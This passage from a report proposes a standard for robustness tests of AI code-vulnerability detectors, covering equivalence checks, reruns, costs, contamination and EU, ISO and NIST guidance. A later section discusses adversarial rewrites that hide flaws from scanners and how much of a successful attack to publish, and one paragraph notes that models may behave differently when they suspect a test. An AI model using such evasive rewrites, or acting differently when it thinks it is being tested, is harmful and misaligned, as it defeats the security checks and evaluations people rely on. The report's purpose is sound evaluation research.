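| Evidence of equivalence | Both versions build and give the same output on a published set of inputs | Penalising a model for noticing that the program has changed |
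| Evidence that the flaw survives | A triggering input that works on both versions or, where none exists, an expert's check | Counting a flaw that the edit removed as a miss |
| Oracle | The rule for a right answer, and its error rate on a sample that people have checked | Mistaking code that avoids warnings for safe code |
| Threat model | Who makes the edits, what they can see and how many attempts they get | Reading an average as protection against an attacker |
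| Reruns | At least three runs on every version, including the original | Blaming an edit for a chance flip |
| Scores and uncertainty | Clean score, losses, gains and false alarms on patched code, each with a margin of error | Rating a detector that flags everything as robust |
| Report | Every answer, the scoring program, and the date each test item became public | Publishing a total that nobody can check |
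| Upkeep | A named maintainer, a list of changes and a rule for withdrawing faulty items | Ranking models that took different versions of the test |

The two evidence requirements limit which functions a suite can check. Many functions in datasets such as Devign don't build on their own, so a suite that requires a build has to leave them out or report them separately as unchecked.

Much of the rest is ordinary good practice in testing AI. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends version numbers, repeated runs and full logs. Some of its advice needs adapting for robustness. For example, it suggests three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0, in which the first part changes after a major redesign, the second after an addition and the third after a bug fix. But adding one perturbation to a catalogue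 can lower complete resistance, and fixing a scoring bug can change which answers count as right, so a robustness suite should change the first part after any edit that could affect a score.

NAAIMES also warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The tester should use one provider for all versions of the code and run the versions in mixed order. If the originals ran on Monday and the rewritten versions on Friday, a change in the provider's settings on Wednesday would look like an effect of the edits.

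Models may also behave differently when the input suggests that they are being tested. Dead code could suggest this, since few programmers would write it on purpose, and a lower score might then have little to do with how well the model reads code. Edits that programmers really make are less likely to cause this problem.

When the oracle is a language model, people have to check a representative sample of its verdicts. For a robustness test, that sample must include answers to both original and rewritten inputs, because an oracle that is accurate on the originals might be less accurate on the rewritten ones. Checking the catalogue of edits is also useful. Tran found two bugs in the perturbation code by measuring whether its edits preserve meaning.

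### A test record for `read_name`

Here is a complete record for one edit, with invented results. The detector checks `read_name` before and after a programmer moves the copy into a helper function, and it checks the patched version before and after the same edit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" and give the reason |
| Unit of code | `read_name` and the lines of program B that call it |
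| System tested | Detector D, version of 1 December 2026; provider P; prompt 3; temperature 0; no tools; one answer per run |
| Catalogue entry | Version 1.0.0, "move call to helper", applied once; no random choices |
| Evidence of equivalence | Both versions build and give the same output for every length from 0 to 1,000, with 100 random names for each |
| Evidence that the flaw survives | With a length of −1, a sanitizer reports a negative size at `memcpy` in both vulnerable versions and no error in either patched one |
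| Oracle | The stored label, which the −1 test confirms; a person reads the reasons |
| Threat model | Ordinary maintenance by someone who isn't trying to fool the detector |
| Reruns | Three on each of the four programs, in mixed order |
| Score, vulnerable code | 3 of 3 right before the edit, 1 of 3 after |
| Score, patched code | 2 of 3 right before the edit, 3 of 3 after |
| Uncertainty | Too few runs to judge a single function; the counts go into the suite's totals |
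| Report | Code, prompts, all 12 answers and the scoring program |
| Already public? | Yes. MITRE's example for CWE-195 is nearly the same function |
| Upkeep | Maintainer M; last check on 1 December 2026; no known errors |

With the patched version included, the detector answered "vulnerable" in 4 of 6 runs before the edit and 1 of 6 after it, so the edit seems to have made the detector less likely to give that answer at all. The results for the vulnerable version alone suggest instead that the edit hid the flaw.

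Either impression could be due to chance. Three runs per version are too few to tell whether an edit changed the detector's accuracy on one function, even if it goes from three right answers to none. There are 20 ways to divide three right and three wrong answers between two groups of three, and 2 of them put all the right answers in one group. If the edit had no effect, a split that extreme would still occur 10% of the time. The suite therefore needs many functions to detect an effect.

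### What the test would cost

Suppose a team tests one agent on 200 tasks with ten perturbations. It runs the agent three times on every rewritten version and three times on every original, with a cap of $2 a run:

```
200 tasks × 10 perturbations × 3 runs = 6,000 runs
200 originals × 3 runs                =   600 runs
6,600 runs × $2                       = $13,200 at most
```

The total is a maximum because a run that finishes early costs less. A detector that reads single functions is far cheaper. At one cent a call, the same 6,600 runs would cost $66.

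Three clean runs per task are enough for averages, but measuring complete resistance takes eleven, one to identify the correct detections and ten to match the ten perturbations. The eight extra runs per task add 1,600 runs and $3,200 to the plan. Adding a patched copy of every task, with 33 runs each, costs another $13,200. This brings the full test to 14,800 runs and up to $29,600.

The rewritten code also needs checking. Two hundred tasks and ten perturbations make 2,000 rewritten versions. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours at the pace of Li and colleagues' experts, who spent about half an hour on each. A team could instead read 59 random versions of each perturbation, which would take about 295 hours. If it finds no errors in a perturbation's sample, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of that perturbation's versions are faulty. For the first agent tested, the checking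 may well cost more than the runs, but later teams can reuse the checked versions for free.

Paying for more tasks makes the estimate more precise. Suppose an edit makes the agent lose 15% of the tasks and gain 5%, for a net drop of 10 points. With one run per version, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for 200 tasks, so the real drop probably lies between 4 and 16 points. With 20 tasks, the margin is about 19 points, so the result would be compatible with no drop.

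The same 6,600 runs could instead cover 600 tasks with one run per version. That gives a more precise average, because differences between tasks usually add more uncertainty than differences between runs. But a single run of each version can't show how often answers flip by chance, and this design requires preparing three times as many tasks. A good compromise is to run each version once for most tasks and several times for a random subset.

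The 200 tasks should also be ones that nobody used to improve the prompt. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. Under that split, keeping 200 tasks for the final result would require 667 to 1,000 in total. But NAAIMES adds that the size of the tuning set matters more than its share, so a few dozen extra tasks for tuning may be enough.

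### When a model has seen the test

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items. The model might then recall that a function is vulnerable without analysing it. The risk is high in code security because researchers build tests from the same public code and vulnerability records that AI developers use for training.

*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih et al., 2026) describes a way to measure and correct for overlap between training and test data. The method first finds near-duplicates, shared boilerplate and other similarities, and weights training records to account for them. It then applies statistical tests to the model's answers to find results that don't fit genuine reasoning at the observed accuracy. In experiments on classifying vulnerabilities, overlap raised scores, and the gain disappeared on records that didn't overlap. On the controlled data, a classical machine-learning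 pipeline beat a combination of five neural networks by more than 13 percentage points.

The experiments suggest that overlap caused the gain, since a general improvement would have shown up on the other records too. But outsiders can't repeat the first step on most commercial language models because they can't see the training data.

Contamination makes robustness results hard to interpret. If a model recognises `read_name` only because it has memorised MITRE's example for CWE-195, renaming `n` may stop it from recognising the function. The resulting flip looks like brittleness, but the model may never have been able to find this flaw by reading the code.

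A tester can separate the two explanations by including flaws that became public after the model's training ended. These results are invented:

| Functions | Original | Renamed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public before training ended | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Public after training ended | 72% | 68% | 4 points |

If both groups are equally difficult, about 4 of the 20 points come from ordinary sensitivity to names and the other 16 from memorisation. A company that scans private code should then expect a clean score nearer 72% than 90%, and a loss of about 4 points from renaming, because the model hasn't seen that code. Newer flaws may be harder to find, so the tester should match the groups by type of flaw and length of code.

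This method needs a steady supply of new flaws, because they soon become old. An easier check is to rewrite every function once, keep the result private and use it as the starting point for further edits. If the model's score falls by 20 points on the first rewrite and by almost nothing on the next few, memorisation is a likely cause. If the model instead struggles with unfamiliar names, its score should also vary from one renamed version to another.

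Memorisation can also hide brittleness. When identifiers are renamed, a model may still recognise a famous flaw from the comments and surrounding structure, and repeat the right verdict. The same renaming might cause it to fail on unfamiliar code, where it would have to work out the answer.

### Fixed or changing, public or hidden

A fixed catalogue of edits lets people compare this year's models with last year's, but developers can train on it, and Risse and Böhme found that such training doesn't protect a detector against other edits. If the catalogue changes every year, it is harder to train for, but a lower score may then mean only that the new edits are harder.

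Tran didn't include a fixed selection of perturbations in perturber, because it would build one experiment's choices into a tool meant for many. That is sensible for a toolkit, but a standard exists so that people make the same choices. A standard could combine the two approaches with a catalogue of seven permanent perturbations and three new ones each year. Suppose a model keeps 95% of its correct detections under the permanent perturbations and 75% under the new ones. To find out whether its developers trained on the permanent ones, the tester can run a model that predates the catalogue. If that model also does 20 points worse on the new perturbations, they are simply harder.

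A standard would have to make a similar choice about whether to publish its tasks. Public tasks end up in training data, but anyone can inspect them and report mistakes. Such checks matter in this field, where audits of one dataset found that between 24% and 68% of its "vulnerable" labels were right. Outsiders could not have done those audits on a hidden dataset.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has a voluntary programme called the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't cover code yet.

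Hidden tasks are difficult to keep secret. To test a commercial model, the organiser normally has to send the code to the company that runs it, which may then have a copy. The organiser needs either an agreement that the company won't keep the code or train on it, or a way to run the model on the organiser's own machines. Because the tasks are hidden, other people also have to trust the organiser's labels.

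The best arrangement is probably a public set for development and a hidden set, which outside auditors may read, for the reported score. When the organiser replaces the hidden set, it can publish the old one so that anyone can check the earlier results. This takes more work than using either set alone, because somebody has to keep producing new tasks with verified flaws.

### One score or a profile

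A single score is easy to put in a table, and buyers will probably ask for one. The trouble is that it requires a decision about how much each part counts. Take two invented detectors:

| | Correct detections kept under ordinary edits | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 20% |
| Detector B | 85% | 60% |

With equal weights, A scores 57.5% and B scores 72.5%. A scores higher only if ordinary edits count for more than 80% of the total weight. A company that scans its own programmers' work might reasonably choose A, while a project that accepts code from strangers should choose B, so no single set of weights suits both.

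Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends a profile with separate scores for consistency between runs, robustness, safety, and how well an agent can predict its own failures. The researchers studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models have since replaced the ones they studied. But if accuracy and reliability can improve at such different rates, a score that combines them will not show which one changed.

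The profile must also report gains and losses separately. In early results from Tran, swapping easily confused words left every model's total accuracy almost unchanged, even though about fifty of each model's answers changed.

A long profile lets a company advertise whichever number looks best. A standard could prevent this by requiring the same few numbers every time, such as the clean score, the average under ordinary edits, complete resistance and the false-alarm rate on patched code. Teams should also choose their main scores before they see the results. NAAIMES describes this practice, preregistration, as writing down and approving the planned experiments in advance.

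### How much of a successful attack to publish

The requirement to publish every answer conflicts with security when the test includes deliberate attacks. NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton University researchers strongly support it because others can't otherwise check how an agent behaved. But the transcript of a successful attack on a scanner contains the code that got past the scanner, and may also reveal hidden tasks.

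Publishing lets developers of other detectors test for the same weakness, shows customers what a scanner misses, and lets readers confirm that the flaw was still there. Secrecy may not delay attackers for long, because Cao and colleagues spent about $0.51 in model fees for each flow they hid from CodeQL, and an attacker could do the same.

Researchers have the strongest reason to withhold material from publication when the code contains an unfixed flaw in real software, or when an attack works against a product in use. The product's vendor may need months to retrain a detector, and the retrained model may still fail on a slightly different edit. In the meantime, a ready-made program that searches for successful rewrites would save attackers work.

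A standard could require immediate publication of the type of edit, the success rate, the number of attempts and the checks confirming that the flaw survived the edit. Published examples would come from artificial code or flaws fixed long ago. The affected company and independent reviewers would get the full material at once. Everyone else would get it after an agreed date, except for anything that exposes an unfixed flaw or a task still in use. Without a fixed date, a company could delay an embarrassing result indefinitely.

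### What the EU, ISO and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. It separates resilience to errors and faults from resilience to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. It names no test, catalogue or minimum score, but directs the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness score.

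These duties don't apply yet. The Council of the EU (2026) approved an amendment on 29 June 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July. The amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. The high-risk uses include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, so most tools that search code for flaws probably fall outside them.

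*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses these provisions to help the people who will write the missing standards and benchmarks. The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which, as NAAIMES notes, requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the result is true in the test setting and doesn't come from flaws in the method, and external validity means that it carries over to real conditions. These requirements are useful for robustness tests, but they don't specify which edits to apply.

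The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report describing existing methods. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a published standard on choosing and using formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the allowed changes, and code security has no agreed definition. Part 3, on statistical methods, is more relevant to reruns and margins of error. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* page lists it as a draft under development, with voting closed.

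NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NAAIMES was still citing that draft in July. According to the Princeton comment, the draft focuses on what models can do but says that many of its practices also apply to robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. That definition is broad enough to include generalisation to new kinds of software, so two teams could follow it and test different things.

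Two other NIST documents cover individual items. AI 800-3 is about uncertainty. In it, NIST used 22 language models and three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate accuracy on tasks beyond those in the test and separate the sources of variation. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft of 9 November, sets out common terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which a threat model could use. NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until 18 December. (The agency's newest draft on evaluation, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how much AI helps people carry out tasks. "SI" stands for super intelligence.)

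Set against the eleven items, the official texts leave these gaps:

| Item | Most useful official guidance | What a code-security standard must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Task and unit of code | NAAIMES: define what the test measures | How much surrounding code to supply |
| System tested | NAAIMES: record version, provider and settings | Which harnesses and budgets to use for agents |
| Catalogue | NAAIMES: label versions | Which edits to include |
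| Evidence of equivalence | No specific requirement in Article 15 or NAAIMES | What evidence is enough |
| Evidence that the flaw survives | No specific requirement in Article 15 or NAAIMES | What evidence is enough |
| Oracle | NAAIMES: check model judges against people | How to judge security as well as function |
| Threat model | Hamin: common terms | Which attackers to test against |
| Reruns | NAAIMES: run several trials | How many |
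| Scores and uncertainty | NIST AI 800-3 and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Which robustness scores everyone must report |
| Report | NAAIMES: keep full logs | What to publish, and when |
| Upkeep | NAAIMES: label versions and document known limits | Who maintains the suite, and who pays |

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) also announced a draft of a more general framework in August, with comments due by 6 October. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of a single test for everyone. A company could use it to design a good robustness test for its own scanner, but two companies that followed all four stages could still choose different edits and oracles. Their scores would then be no easier to compare than those in the research papers.
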